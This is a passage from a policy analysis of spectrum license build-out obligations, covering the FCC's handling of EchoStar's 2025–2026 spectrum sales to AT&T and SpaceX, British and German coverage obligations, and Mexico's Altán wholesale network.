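The extension did not last. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, complained that Dish "barely uses" its spectrum to serve American mobile customers. Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman in 2025, objected to the 2024 agreement and threatened to revoke licenses, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026). The FCC opened two inquiries into EchoStar.

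EchoStar withheld an interest payment of about $326 million on May 30, 2025 and another of $183 million on June 2. By June 6, newspapers were reporting that it might file for bankruptcy. It made both payments within the thirty-day grace period, then said it would skip another $114 million due on July 1. The missed payments could mean that EchoStar was running out of money, but they could also be a response to the inquiries, since lenders are wary of a borrower whose most valuable assets a regulator may revoke.

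On August 26 EchoStar announced that it would sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licenses to AT&T for $23 billion. Its press release described the sale as a step "toward resolving" the FCC's inquiries. On September 7 EchoStar signed a contract to sell the AWS-4 and H-block licenses to SpaceX, and it added the unpaired AWS-3 licenses in November.

Carr wrote to EchoStar on September 8, the day after it signed the SpaceX contract. Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025) reported that the FCC was dropping both inquiries. Carr also told staff to dismiss a petition from VTel, a smaller company that had asked the FCC to reconsider its treatment of EchoStar's build-out.

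### Whether EchoStar had missed its deadlines

FCC staff approved both sales on May 12, 2026. As with Verizon's handset waivers, the commissioners did not vote. The Rural Wireless Association, which had fought waivers in the 700 MHz band, argued that EchoStar had failed to build and that the FCC should reclaim the spectrum and auction it.

The deadlines for AWS-4, the H block and unpaired AWS-3 had all passed by then. Under the band rules, a licensee automatically loses its license for any area where it misses the final target. But EchoStar had filed construction notices for some licenses and requests for more time on the rest, so the FCC still listed all of them as active. The FCC said nothing in its rules barred the sale of these licenses, "whether they are constructed or not". It then gave SpaceX new deadlines and declared EchoStar's notices and requests moot.

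The FCC therefore never decided whether EchoStar had met its 2025 deadlines. An unanswered extension request protects a license as well as a granted one, at least until a buyer arrives. The FCC also waived the rule that ends a license after 180 days without service, because EchoStar was closing its network and SpaceX would not use the old equipment.

### The new duties on AT&T and SpaceX

AT&T's licenses cover about 99 percent of the population. The company asked for more time to build at 600 MHz, and the FCC agreed on condition that it build faster than it had proposed. AT&T had also asked for a waiver of the limit that barred any company from holding more than 40 megahertz of the 3.45 GHz band in one area. That limit expired as planned on January 4, 2026, four months before the FCC ruled, so AT&T no longer needed the waiver.

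SpaceX plans to use its licenses for direct-to-device service, in which satellites connect to ordinary phones. A satellite and a cell tower cannot effectively serve the same place on the same frequencies because their signals interfere. The old requirement would have forced SpaceX to build towers where it wanted to use satellites. The FCC waived it and set new requirements that SpaceX must meet outdoors across 90 percent of the land in each license area.

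| Deadline | Minimum ratio of signal to interference and noise | Minimum upload speed for all but the slowest 5 percent of users | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2029 | 5 decibels (about 3 to 1) | 100 kilobits per second per megahertz | 70 percent |
| November 30, 2031 | 5 decibels (about 3 to 1) | 200 kilobits per second per megahertz | 80 percent |
| November 30, 2036 | 10 decibels (10 to 1) | 300 kilobits per second per megahertz | 90 percent |

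The FCC called these milestones "on par with a similarly situated terrestrial wireless network". They are stricter on land coverage, since EchoStar only had to reach 70 or 75 percent of the population. But satellites easily cover land because they pass over both ranches and cities, while providing capacity is harder because everyone under a satellite's beam shares it.

The capacity requirement is modest. By 2029 each beam must deliver download speeds of 300 kilobits per second per megahertz, rising to 600 in 2036. An AWS-4 license has 10 megahertz for downloads, so each beam must provide 3 megabits per second at first and 6 at the end, shared by all its users. SpaceX says its system will have more than 100 times the capacity of its first-generation service and will feel much like current LTE in most places, which would easily meet the requirement. But SpaceX could also keep the licenses with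 a service far weaker than the one the FCC relied on when it granted the waiver.

The FCC improved on self-certification by requiring SpaceX to submit measurements or customer data, such as field tests or network logs, within six months of each milestone. FCC staff must approve the method beforehand. Straight Path would have had trouble meeting these requirements with the filings it made.

The penalties are not certain to apply, even if SpaceX misses its targets. If it fails the first set of targets on a license, its final deadline comes a year earlier, and failing the second set brings the deadline forward two more years. If it fails the final set, it loses that license. But each penalty applies when SpaceX has "failed to meet all of" the requirements, and a lawyer could argue that meeting just one of them is enough to avoid the penalty. The FCC also said that SpaceX could seek a waiver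 if it needed more time in the H block, half of which is not yet covered by satellite standards.

A trust may hold the licenses for SpaceX until November 2027, while the company obtains foreign approvals and prepares its satellites. A French telecommunications union complained that this left the market opportunity "sterilised for the next 2 years". The FCC replied that the new milestones would take care of the problem, though the first falls two years after November 2027. The final deadline for AWS-4 is now more than 23 years after the FCC first allowed a ground-based mobile network in that spectrum.

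### The companies that built the network

The subsidiary Dish Wireless had leased the tower space and hired the contractors to build what the licenses required, while other subsidiaries held the licenses. Starting in September 2025, Dish Wireless sent notices to thousands of its suppliers saying that the spectrum sales excused it from its contracts. It told one supplier, a telephone cooperative in South Carolina, that Dish Wireless did not own the licenses and would receive none of the proceeds from their sale.

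More than 200 lawsuits followed. Tower companies and others sought over $7 billion, according to *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust* (Neenan, 2026). *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (Capacity, 2026) valued the unpaid contracts at more than $9 billion.

Suppliers asked the FCC to make the company honor its contracts. EchoStar answered that it had already settled with hundreds of vendors and that any escrow condition would be illegal and unmanageable. The FCC left the disputes to the courts but required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a trust fund, about 6 percent of the sale price. The fund works as follows:

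1. A supplier must first obtain a final judgment, an arbitration award or a settlement. By filing a claim, it gives up any other way of collecting that debt from EchoStar.
2. The fund pays claims of $100,000 or less as the trustee approves them.
3. Every six months, it pays larger claims for bills already due and for the cost of removing equipment.
4. After five years, it pays claims for lost future rent and profits from whatever remains.
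5. If money runs short at either of the last two stages, the claimants at that stage share it in proportion to their claims. Anything left at the end returns to EchoStar.

The FCC acknowledged that this condition was unusual. It gave suppliers a source of payment that they had lacked because of the corporate structure. It also gave EchoStar a reason to bargain hard, because EchoStar may get back whatever it saves in settlements.

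### The bankruptcy and the court release

The FCC (2026) approved the fund's terms on June 29, 2026. Dish Wireless and other EchoStar subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in Texas the next day. The television companies in the group, including Dish TV and Sling TV, entered bankruptcy with $14 billion of debt and proposed to repay some of it with money from AT&T, according to Law360's *DISH Hits Ch. 11 With $14B In Debt*. The AT&T sale closed in late July, and EchoStar paid the $2.4 billion into the fund on July 28.

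The bankruptcy papers showed a possible competing claim on that money. Dish Wireless had paid for its network mainly with a loan from another company in the group, and still owed $8.8 billion. Dish had assigned the right to collect the loan to a trust for certain bondholders of its television business, and the trust might seek repayment from the fund.

If suppliers with $7 billion in valid claims shared the $2.4 billion in proportion to their claims, they would receive roughly 34 cents on the dollar. With the $8.8 billion loan in the same pool, they would receive roughly 15 cents, and more than half of the money could have gone toward the loan. The order of payment would change these figures.

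On July 30 the FCC ruled that only suppliers and contractors that had worked on the network could draw on the fund. It also changed the terms to exclude any claim by EchoStar, its subsidiaries or anyone they had transferred a claim to. EchoStar objected that the agreed terms covered debts "in connection with or related to" the network, and that the FCC was changing a negotiated agreement after the fact. The objection had some basis, since EchoStar had already paid the money into the fund. But the 2026 approval order had defined claims as payment for goods, services and work on the network, and reserved the FCC's right to change the process.

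Dish Wireless also argued that it owed its suppliers nothing because Carr had forced EchoStar to sell. It called this a *force majeure*, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from a contract. But EchoStar negotiated the sales and received the proceeds, which weakens the argument. Dish Wireless's answer depends on treating itself as separate from EchoStar, since only the parent was paid. It also asked the judge to freeze suits against EchoStar, according to Law360's *Dish Sues To Block Suits By 5G Network Providers*.

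In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington, at the Justice Department's request, released Dish from its separate commitment to build and run a national 5G network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. Dish no longer had the spectrum to fulfill it. The department had obtained the commitment in order to preserve competition after the T-Mobile merger, but asked the court to end it with no replacement carrier in place.

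The television business left bankruptcy around the end of September (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Wireless Bankruptcy Pause to Continue*). The Dish Wireless case had been on hold since September 14 for talks with the tower companies. The talks produced no agreement, and the two sides entered mediation, which the judge extended to November 18 (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks*).

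On December 4 Dish told the judge that it had settled 40 of the larger claims, totaling $2.74 billion, for about $804 million, or about 29 cents on the dollar on average. *Dish Reaches Settlements with Former Business Partners for $824 Million* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Crown Castle, the tower company seeking the most money, had not settled. If the fund pays the full $824 million in settlements, nearly $1.6 billion will remain for Crown Castle and other claimants.

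The suppliers' losses could also make it more expensive for a new carrier to meet future build-out requirements. Such a carrier depends on tower owners and contractors who are willing to invest before it has many customers. After Dish, they have good reason to demand more money in advance or a guarantee from the company that owns the licenses.

### Did the deadlines work?

Supporters of the sales say the pressure finally put idle spectrum to use. Their best evidence is the 3.45 GHz band, which AT&T began using under short-term leases before the FCC approved the purchase. According to FCC figures reported by Converge Digest, AT&T had put the frequencies on nearly 23,000 cell sites, and download speeds had risen by up to 80 percent for mobile users and 55 percent for home internet customers. The two companies had told the FCC that this spectrum was previously unused.

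That is a large gain in a short time, but Dish bought the 3.45 GHz licenses in 2022, after the merger commitments, so the repeatedly renegotiated deadlines had little to do with them. The 65 megahertz sold to SpaceX, out of roughly 115 that changed hands, can't be used until new satellites are in place, so for that spectrum the sale has so far only replaced Dish's promises with SpaceX's.

The outcome also weakens the threat of forfeiture for the next company. EchoStar risked losing its licenses but sold them at market prices instead. When Straight Path settled with the FCC, it gave the Treasury 20 percent of its license proceeds. The same share of EchoStar's $42.6 billion would have been about $8.5 billion, but the FCC did not require any share in its SpaceX order. The FCC had reasons to treat EchoStar more gently. EchoStar had built a network, and the FCC had not found that it broke its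 commitments. Taking the licenses back would probably have meant years in court, as the AWS-3 defaults had.

### Did the extensions reward waiting?

A second view is that the FCC rewarded Dish for waiting. The agency wrote that controversy over EchoStar's use of these frequencies had "persisted for more than a decade" and that the spectrum had been "underutilized". Dish kept its licenses through each extension and then, between August and November 2025, agreed to sell them. SpaceX is paying about half of its price in its own stock, so EchoStar will also share in any profit SpaceX makes.

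Part of the sale price only offset earlier costs. Northstar and SNR paid $9.8 billion for their AWS-3 licenses alone, Dish bought others at auction, and the network cost more than $13 billion. EchoStar reported an operating loss of $17.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $15 billion. This spending doesn't settle whether Dish meant to run a network or only to hold spectrum. A company that only wanted to hold spectrum would have preferred to avoid most of the construction, but Dish may have built the network to keep licenses that turned out to be worth three times what the network cost.

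It is harder to show that the extensions deprived the country of a fourth carrier. The trade publication Capacity described the sale as the collapse of the most ambitious American attempt to create one. But the extensions gave Dish more time to build a network. Strict enforcement in 2020 or 2024 would have ended the attempt sooner, and the three large carriers might well have bought the spectrum. The country lost its fourth carrier when regulators let T-Mobile absorb Sprint, relying on a promise from Dish, which had yet to build a mobile network.

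Boost Mobile still exists, but now relies on AT&T, a competitor, for its radio network. Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, a research group, supported the SpaceX sale for its rural coverage, but told the FCC that the sale would not improve competition "in the foreseeable future". SpaceX may eventually prove them wrong. In November 2026 it announced plans to build tens of thousands of cell sites on the ground, starting in 2027, Neenan reported.

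### Did politics decide it?

The third explanation is that EchoStar sold because the government wanted it to. The FCC had granted more time for the build-out in 2024 but reopened the matter within months, under a new administration. SpaceX complained about Dish's use of the spectrum, FCC chairman Brendan Carr threatened the licenses, and SpaceX then bought many of them. The FCC ended its inquiries the day after the contract. Ars Technica concluded that Carr had "essentially forced" the sale.

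Other facts complicate this account. AT&T, which had not made the complaint, paid more than SpaceX did. EchoStar was still asking for extensions on some licenses in 2025, so the chairman did not invent the build-out problem. The FCC also imposed the $2.4 billion fund over EchoStar's objections and later ruled against the company on who could draw from it, which is not how an agency would normally treat a favored seller. Dish's argument that Carr forced the sales deserves some caution, because the company would escape billions of dollars in debts if a court accepted it. A court may never rule on that argument, because the claims are now being settled one by one.

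Given the timing, political pressure very likely determined when EchoStar sold its spectrum, and it may have influenced who bought it. EchoStar was vulnerable to that pressure because each renegotiation had replaced a fixed rule with a bargain that a later FCC chairman could reopen. By 2025 the company needed the FCC's goodwill to keep licenses worth more than $40 billion.

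## Coverage obligations in British and German auctions

The 2008 C-block auction could not isolate the cost of openness because the block differed from its neighbors in several ways. Britain came closer to isolating the cost of a license condition in early 2013, when its communications regulator, Ofcom, sold 800 MHz spectrum in five lots. Four lots had 10 megahertz each and no coverage obligation. The fifth had 20 megahertz and required its holder to offer mobile broadband to almost the whole population. Companies could therefore bid for 20 megahertz with the obligation or, by combining two smaller lots, without it.

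### The price of one obligation

Ofcom estimated beforehand that the coverage obligation would cost £200 million, so it set reserve prices of £250 million for the lot with the obligation and £450 million for two lots without it. Bidders closed this gap completely during the rounds of rising prices, according to *Spectrum Auctions* (Myers 2023). Myers was Ofcom's director of competition economics and worked on the auction.

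Companies then submitted sealed bids for combinations of lots. Each winner paid what its lots were worth to the other bidders, or the reserve price if that was higher. O2, the mobile brand of Telefónica UK, won the lot with the coverage obligation. The prices below come from Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz spectrum*.

| Winner | 800 MHz spectrum | Coverage duty | Price of that spectrum | Price per megahertz |
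|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | 20 megahertz | Yes | £550 million | £27.5 million |
| Vodafone | 20 megahertz | No | £542–609 million | £27.1–30.4 million |
| EE | 10 megahertz | No | £225 million | £22.5 million |
| Three | 10 megahertz | No | £225 million | £22.5 million |

These prices are a poor guide to the cost of the coverage obligation. O2 paid more per megahertz than EE and Three, although only O2 had to meet the coverage target. EE paid the reserve price because nobody else would have bought its lot, and Three bought spectrum that Ofcom had set aside on easier terms to promote competition. Vodafone is the best comparison, but it bought a package that included other frequencies, and Ofcom found several defensible ways to divide the package price between them.

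The bids are better evidence of how bidders valued the coverage duty. O2 offered £1,219.003 million for 20 megahertz with the duty and £1,000 less without it, while Vodafone wanted a £31 million discount to accept it. Under Ofcom's pricing rule, O2 was charged the value that the other companies lost because it took part, based on how they would have divided the spectrum without it.

| Change if O2 had not taken part | Effect on the value of the other bids |
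|---|---|
| Vodafone takes the lot with the duty instead of two small lots, and one lot fewer at 2.6 GHz | −£33 million |
| EE takes one of the freed small lots and gives up a 2.6 GHz lot | +£310.5 million |
| The other small lot goes unsold, valued at its reserve price | +£225 million |
| BT's subsidiary Niche swaps one 2.6 GHz lot for a less valuable one | −£52.5 million |
| Three takes two 2.6 GHz lots | +£100 million |
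| **O2's price** | **£550 million** |

The duty accounts for £31 million of the £33 million in the first row. O2 received this £31 million discount for a duty that, judging by its own bids, cost it nothing. In this kind of auction, the winner's discount depends on what the duty would cost the runner-up. If Vodafone had shared Ofcom's £200 million estimate and the other bids had stayed the same, O2 might have paid up to £169 million less for the same duty.

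Myers concludes from O2's bids that the duty's net cost to O2 was zero. But O2 may have reached a spending limit. Colville, in *Analysys Mason*, suggests that it was dividing a fixed budget between 800 MHz and other spectrum. A company that can spend at most £1,219 million will bid that amount for either version of the license, even if it much prefers the one without the duty. Vodafone's bids are more informative because they distinguished between the two versions. They implied a cost of between zero and £30 million, depending on what else Vodafone won. EE seemed less willing to take on the duty.

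The lot with the coverage obligation was also slightly better placed, at the top of the band. Vodafone bid to avoid the bottom, possibly because of interference with television. It paid about £8 million extra for its preferred position, according to Ofcom's *Award of the 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz spectrum bands* (2013). An advantage of that size could have offset only a small part of a £200 million cost.

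If the duty cost this little, O2 had probably planned to build most of the network anyway. O2 ended up with wider 4G coverage than its rivals, but that could be because of the duty or because it chose to compete on coverage.

### How Ofcom measured O2's coverage

O2's license required it to offer indoor download speeds of at least 2 megabits per second by December 31, 2017. The service had to reach areas where 98 percent of the UK population lived, and at least 95 percent in each of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. At 800 MHz, the requirement covered only indoor locations where the walls weakened the signal by no more than 13.2 decibels, a loss that leaves about a twentieth of its power.

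Ofcom tested compliance with a computer model, which Ofcom's *4G Coverage Obligation Notice of Compliance Verification Methodology* (2017) describes:

1. O2 supplied the location, height, power and antenna direction of every site.
2. For each place where people lived, the model calculated the signals from the 20 nearest sites, allowing for hills, buildings and trees.
3. It simulated random variation in those signals. A place counted as covered if the signal was strong enough compared with interference and noise in at least 90 percent of cases.
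4. It added up the people in covered places and stopped once the total passed all the targets.

Ofcom had published the first version of this method in November 2012, so bidders knew how it would judge them. Five weeks before the deadline, it revised the method to count narrower 4G channels and an older 3G technology. The license allowed this because it specified a speed, not a technology, but the change made it easier for O2 to comply.

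In March 2018, Ofcom's spectrum director confirmed in a letter, *O2's data coverage obligation* (Marnick, 2018), that O2 had met the obligation. O2 had supplied the site data that January in response to a formal request, and Ofcom had run further tests to understand where the data came from. This was a stronger check than American self-certification, although Ofcom still relied on O2 to describe its sites accurately.

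The public heard a simplified version of O2's obligation, which promised indoor coverage for 98 percent of the population. Myers reports that Ofcom measured good indoor coverage at only 95 percent of premises in 2018. O2 had still met its obligation, because the license required less than the public version suggested.

Ofcom's earlier experience with 3G had been worse. The licenses Britain auctioned in 2000 required coverage of 80 percent of the population by the end of 2007 but did not specify the quality of service. Ofcom settled on a way to measure it less than a year before the deadline. In 2010 the government raised the target to 90 percent in a package that also made the licenses indefinite. Vodafone fell short of that target and had to upgrade 129 transmitter sites. Ofcom then took no further action, according to ISPreview's *Vodafone Finally Meets UK 3G Mobile Broadband Coverage Requirement*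 (2014).

### The plan to auction coverage separately

When Ofcom attached the coverage obligation to one lot in 2013, the same bidding decided who got that spectrum and who had to provide the coverage. The highest bidder for such a lot may be the company that can build rural coverage at the lowest cost, or just the one that most needs the spectrum. In December 2018, Ofcom proposed selling the spectrum and the obligation separately in its next auction of low-frequency spectrum.

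Companies would bid for spectrum as usual and could also bid for two coverage lots, each with a duty to cover 90 percent of the country's land. A company that took a coverage lot would get a discount on its spectrum. The discount would start at £300 million to £400 million, Ofcom's estimate of what the coverage was worth to the public, and competition could reduce it.

Ofcom could not legally pay a bidder, so a discount could not exceed the price of the spectrum the company bought. A company might therefore buy extra spectrum just to use its full discount. Ofcom planned to count the resulting loss when deciding whether to award a coverage obligation. For example, coverage might be worth £350 million to the public and cost a company £250 million to build. If the company also takes spectrum that is worth £60 million more to a rival, the total cost is £310 million, and Ofcom would award the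 obligation. If the difference is £120 million, the total cost is £370 million, and Ofcom would not award it.

Austria used a related design in 2020. Its regulator listed 2,100 poorly served municipalities and attached coverage duties for 900 of them to particular spectrum lots. After the spectrum was sold, the winners could compete for discounts in return for covering the other 1,200. Operators agreed to cover about 1,700 municipalities in all. They could choose places close to their existing networks and later swap duties with each other. But Austria based its maximum discounts on estimated costs, so its auction did not test whether coverage was worth the money in the way Ofcom had intended.

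### Why Britain negotiated instead

The governing Conservative Party had promised coverage of 95 percent of the land. Ofcom had chosen 90 percent because each additional area would be more remote, more expensive to reach, and benefit fewer people. The government turned to the four operators to make up the difference.

Ofcom's plan gave the operators a reason to negotiate. They disliked the proposed auction format because they feared rivals could use it to make them pay more. Ofcom needed that format mainly to handle the coverage lots. If the operators settled coverage with the government, Ofcom could drop the lots and use a simpler auction, as it later did. The operators also wanted to establish that the government should help pay for rural coverage.

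The government and the four mobile operators signed the Shared Rural Network agreement in March 2020. It had three advantages over Ofcom's plan. It bound all four operators rather than two, it dealt with places that no operator served, and it reduced costs because the operators agreed to share sites, which Ofcom had no power to order.

The public contribution is £501 million over 20 years, according to the National Audit Office's *Mobile connectivity programme behind schedule*. Two coverage lots at the maximum discount would have cost the Treasury £600 million to £800 million. Competition might have reduced that cost, so the agreement was not necessarily cheaper, but it bought more coverage. Myers, who helped design the auction that the agreement replaced, considers direct purchasing reasonable in this case.

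Ofcom held the delayed auction in 2021 with no coverage duties. The six low-frequency lots comparable to the small lots of 2013 sold for £140 million each, according to Ofcom's *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum bands*. That was well below the 2013 prices for lots with or without a coverage duty, so comparing prices across years reveals little about the cost of coverage. Bidders in 2021 had no reason to deduct the cost of the Shared Rural Network from their bids, since they had to build it whatever they bought.

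### What the operators promised and built

Ofcom wrote the targets into the operators' existing licenses, with their consent. In the first stage, each operator had to cover 88 percent of the land at its own expense by June 30, 2024, mostly by expanding into places that only some operators already served. The second stage relies on public money and includes sites that the Home Office is building for the emergency services.

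Each operator also has targets for the four nations. The table, from Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) coverage obligations*, gives the share of land operators must cover by June 2024 and by January 2027.

| | EE | Three | O2 | Vodafone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 93%, then 94% | 91%, then 91% | 92%, then 93% | 92%, then 92% |
| Northern Ireland | 89%, then 89% | 91%, then 91% | 91%, then 92% | 93%, then 93% |
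| Scotland | 75%, then 81% | 72%, then 78% | 75%, then 81% | 76%, then 81% |
| Wales | 83%, then 88% | 83%, then 85% | 82%, then 86% | 82%, then 85% |

Late in 2023, three of the four operators warned the government that they would probably miss the 88 percent target. Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network Coverage Obligations* (2024) reports that only Three fell short, both nationally and in Scotland. Three said it had met both targets by August 22, less than eight weeks late, with predicted coverage of 88.6 percent of the United Kingdom and 76 percent of Scotland, four points above its Scottish target. Ofcom drove about 2,500 miles to check the new coverage and decided not to take enforcement action, according to its *Shared Rural Network (SRN) Coverage Obligations* (2024).

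For this program, Ofcom used the operators' own coverage models and tested them with measurements from vehicles. It considered a model accurate if its predictions were within 3 decibels of the measured signal, which means the signal could be anywhere from half to twice as strong as predicted. The tests can expose a company that exaggerates its coverage across a region. But the vehicles measured signals along roads, while the targets count all land, so Ofcom relies most on the models in the remote places the program was meant to reach.

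The share of land with service from all four operators rose from 66 percent at the start of 2020 to over 78 percent in 2024. This is a large improvement for customers because in most places they can use only their own operator's network. The government's headline target was easier to meet. It required 95 percent of the land to have service from at least one operator by the end of 2025, and about 91 percent already did in 2020. The figure had reached 94.9 percent by September 2024, according to Mobile UK's *Ofcom Update on SRN Coverage Obligations* (2024), an industry group's summary of Ofcom's findings.

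The second stage of the agreement originally required each operator to cover 90 percent of the land by June 30, 2026. The deadline is now January 31, 2027, and in July 2025 the government and the operators lowered the target to 89.2 percent. The coverage duty had never been part of an auction, so the operators did not have to bid for the easier terms or compensate a losing bidder.

### The German auction of 2019

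Germany attached coverage obligations to all the licenses it sold in 2019. The auction raised about €6.5 billion from three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, and from 1&1, which had until then mostly resold service on other companies' networks. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gave 1&1 lighter obligations because the company had to build a network from scratch.

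| | Established operators | 1&1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations by the end of 2022 | 1,000 each | 1,000 |
| Households | 98 percent in each state, at 100 megabits per second, by the end of 2022 | 25 percent by the end of 2025 and 50 percent by the end of 2030 |
| Roads and railways | Targets for 2022 and 2024 | None |

The Bundesnetzagentur's *End of the period for meeting the coverage obligations* (2023) reports that the established operators largely met the requirement for 1,000 stations but still had gaps along transport routes, especially in tunnels. The operators blamed missing permits, the need to involve third parties, local opposition and nature conservation rules. Some of these obstacles are outside a company's control, but bidders in 2019 could have expected most of them.

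The 5G Observatory reported that 1&1 started its network in December 2022 with five base stations and that the regulator had opened proceedings to fine the company. Basic Thinking (2023) reported that the regulator had told its advisory board it intended to fine 1&1 up to €50,000 per site and might add coercive payments. The maximum fine for 995 missing stations would be €49.75 million, about 5 percent of the roughly €1.07 billion that 1&1 had bid for its licenses.

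Such a fine deters short delays better than long ones. Suppose a station costs €200,000 to build and €20,000 a year to run, and the company pays 8 percent interest. Postponing it for a year saves €36,000, less than the maximum fine. Postponing it for two years saves about €73,000, more than the maximum fine, so the company gains by waiting unless it loses customers. Coercive payments that recur until the company builds would solve this problem.

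### The courts and the free extension

Smaller telephone companies challenged the Bundesnetzagentur's auction rules. They had wanted a wholesale obligation, but the agency only required network owners to negotiate with them. In August 2024 an administrative court in Cologne ruled that the agency had adopted the rules unlawfully. The court found that the transport ministry had put heavy pressure on the agency, which European law requires to be independent, and ordered the agency to decide again on the companies' request. The agency appealed.

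The ruling exposed a weakness in setting rules before an auction. Bidders had paid billions of euros and built networks assuming they would not have to sell capacity on regulated terms. If the agency imposed a wholesale obligation years later, they would bear a cost they had not deducted from their bids; otherwise, the smaller companies would still lack access to the networks despite winning in court.

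In its next decision, in March 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur extended licenses at 800, 1800 and 2600 MHz by five years instead of auctioning the spectrum again when they expired at the end of that year. In return, it required the established operators to cover 99.5 percent of Germany's land at 50 megabits per second from 2030.

Operators have long argued that they can build more towers if they spend less on licenses. This argument is weak if auction payments are a sunk cost, because any extra coverage must then come from the coverage obligation. The government could have attached the same obligation to an auctioned license and collected whatever the license was worth after the cost of complying. The better argument for extending licenses is that an operator that lost its frequencies at auction might have had to cut service in rural areas it already served.

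### Measurement, fines and bargaining

Germany's 1,000-station requirement is much easier to verify than any British target, because a regulator can count stations without modeling signals. But a station on a city rooftop counts as much as one in a valley with no service. Ofcom's targets are closer to what customers notice.

Britain allows larger fines than Germany but has been reluctant to impose them for missed coverage targets. Under the Shared Rural Network, Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10 percent of its gross revenue. It did not fine Three in 2024 and took no further action against Vodafone over 3G. Both companies made up their shortfalls, so the threat of a fine may have been enough. But operators can plan to miss a deadline by a few months if they expect no penalty for it.

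Auctioning a coverage obligation gives the public a price for it, which negotiation does not. The 2013 bids showed that Ofcom had probably overestimated the cost of O2's obligation by well over £100 million. Nobody can check the cost of the Shared Rural Network or the German extension this way, because no rival company made an offer. The British government got more coverage by negotiating than Ofcom had planned to buy, but it also became a partner responsible for some of the funding and sites. That makes it harder to hold the operators to the original terms when the work runs late.

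## Wholesale-only 700 MHz networks in Mexico and Brazil

The FCC refused in 2007 to make 700 MHz licensees sell capacity to resellers. Mexico imposed that duty on a much larger scale. It gave Altán Redes 90 megahertz of the same band and allowed it to sell only to other phone companies. In 2021 Brazil sold a national 700 MHz license to Winity, which also planned to sell wholesale. Altán filed for bankruptcy protection, also in 2021, and Winity gave its license back in 2023.

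### What a regulator has to police

An open-device rule protects the licensee's existing customers, who can usually tell whether their phones work on its network. A wholesale obligation requires the licensee to supply companies that compete for those customers, and it has little effect until someone sets the terms of supply.

Suppose a carrier charges the public $10 a month and sells the same capacity to a reseller for $9. If the reseller matches the $10 price and spends $2 a month per customer on billing and advertising, it loses $1 a month on each customer, even though the carrier hasn't refused to sell to anyone. The carrier could also charge a fair price but give the reseller's customers slower service, or save its best terms for one favored reseller. So a regulator has to police price, quality and equal treatment for as long as the duty lasts.

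A company that sells only wholesale has no retail customers to protect, so it has little reason to squeeze resellers, but it depends on them to fill its network. If a network has a fixed cost of 9,000 million pesos a year, 15 million lines can cover it at 50 pesos a month each. With 5 million lines, the price would have to be 150 pesos. Mexican carriers collected an average of about 151 pesos a month per mobile user in the second quarter of 2026, according to TeleSemana's *México tiene redes, pero sus estadísticas esconden el verdadero problema de conectividad* (2026), so resellers charging that much would have almost nothing left after paying for the network.

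### Mexico's tender for coverage

Before a constitutional reform in June 2013, América Móvil had more than 60 percent of Mexico's mobile market through its subsidiary Telcel, and more than half of fixed broadband, according to Digital Regulation Platform's *Red Compartida, Mexico* (2020). The reform provided for a shared network, the Red Compartida, to help new companies compete as virtual operators, which don't build towers. It also barred companies providing telecommunications services from having influence over how the network is run.

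Mexico's government opened a tender in January 2016 and that November chose Altán, a consortium that included the Mexican companies Axtel and Megacable and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. By the end, Altán was the only eligible bidder (Leins 2019, *Can Red Compartida Disrupt the Mexican Mobile Market?*).

The tender differed from a price auction because the government mainly wanted coverage. It required service for at least 85 percent of the population, and Altán committed to 92.2 percent. A public agency, Promtel, kept the license for the frequencies and leases them to Altán for a yearly fee plus 1 percent of revenue, according to *Supervisión y Verificación de Concesiones en Telecomunicaciones*, a report by the federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación. Altán also received the use of two strands of a national fiber network.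 It had to finance everything else privately and raised $750 million in equity and $1.5 billion in loans, partly from its suppliers Huawei and Nokia. Because there was no rival offer, the government could not tell whether the 92.2 percent commitment was a good deal or unrealistic.

The regulator at the time, the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), approved Altán's standard wholesale terms in February 2018. The terms had to guarantee speed, latency (the delay before data arrives) and availability, and Altán had to offer every service plan to all retailers.

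### How Mexico measured coverage

| Share of population | Original deadline | Revised deadline | Coverage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | March 2018 | None | 32.2 percent |
| 50 percent | January 2020 | None | 50.18 percent |
| 70 percent | January 2022 | November 2022 | 71.7 percent |
| 92.2 percent | January 2024 | January 2028 | Not yet due |

The first two results come from Ortiz (2023) and the third from the IFT. Altán's contract also requires 85 percent by 2027.

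The 70 percent target included a costly "social coverage" duty. IFT defined this as covering 7.2 percent of the population, including at least 82,119 places with fewer than 250 people and 10,592 places with up to 5,000. That is about 8 million people, or fewer than 90 per place on average.

People count as covered only if a phone at the edge of the coverage area can download at 4 megabits per second and upload at 1 in the network's busiest hour. According to IFT's *Informe sobre la evaluación del cumplimiento de las obligaciones de cobertura* (2024), IFT staff first compared Altán's own coverage maps with a population map, which gave the 71.7 percent coverage figure, and then measured speeds in randomly chosen municipalities.

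For the second stage, the IFT calculated that it needed to sample at least 24 of Mexico's 2,456 municipalities. It described its margin of error as 2 percent but in effect entered 2 megabits per second in the formula, half the 4 megabits per second it was checking for downloads. A 2 percent margin would have required more than 1,000 municipalities. The mistake may not have mattered much, because average download speeds in preliminary tests were higher, ranging from 7.5 megabits per second in urban municipalities to 11.5 in suburban ones.

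Promtel also conducts inspections and reported 360 in 2024, 264 of them remote. Its staff visited 72 cell sites in person, in eight of Mexico's 32 states. This is still more checking than the FCC does on a self-certified license.

### Insolvency and rescue

Altán fell behind schedule in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy protection later that year, according to SAMENA Daily News. It had built a network covering half the population before it had enough customers to pay for the network. It left insolvency proceedings in 2022 and took in only 1,155 million pesos in the last quarter of that year.

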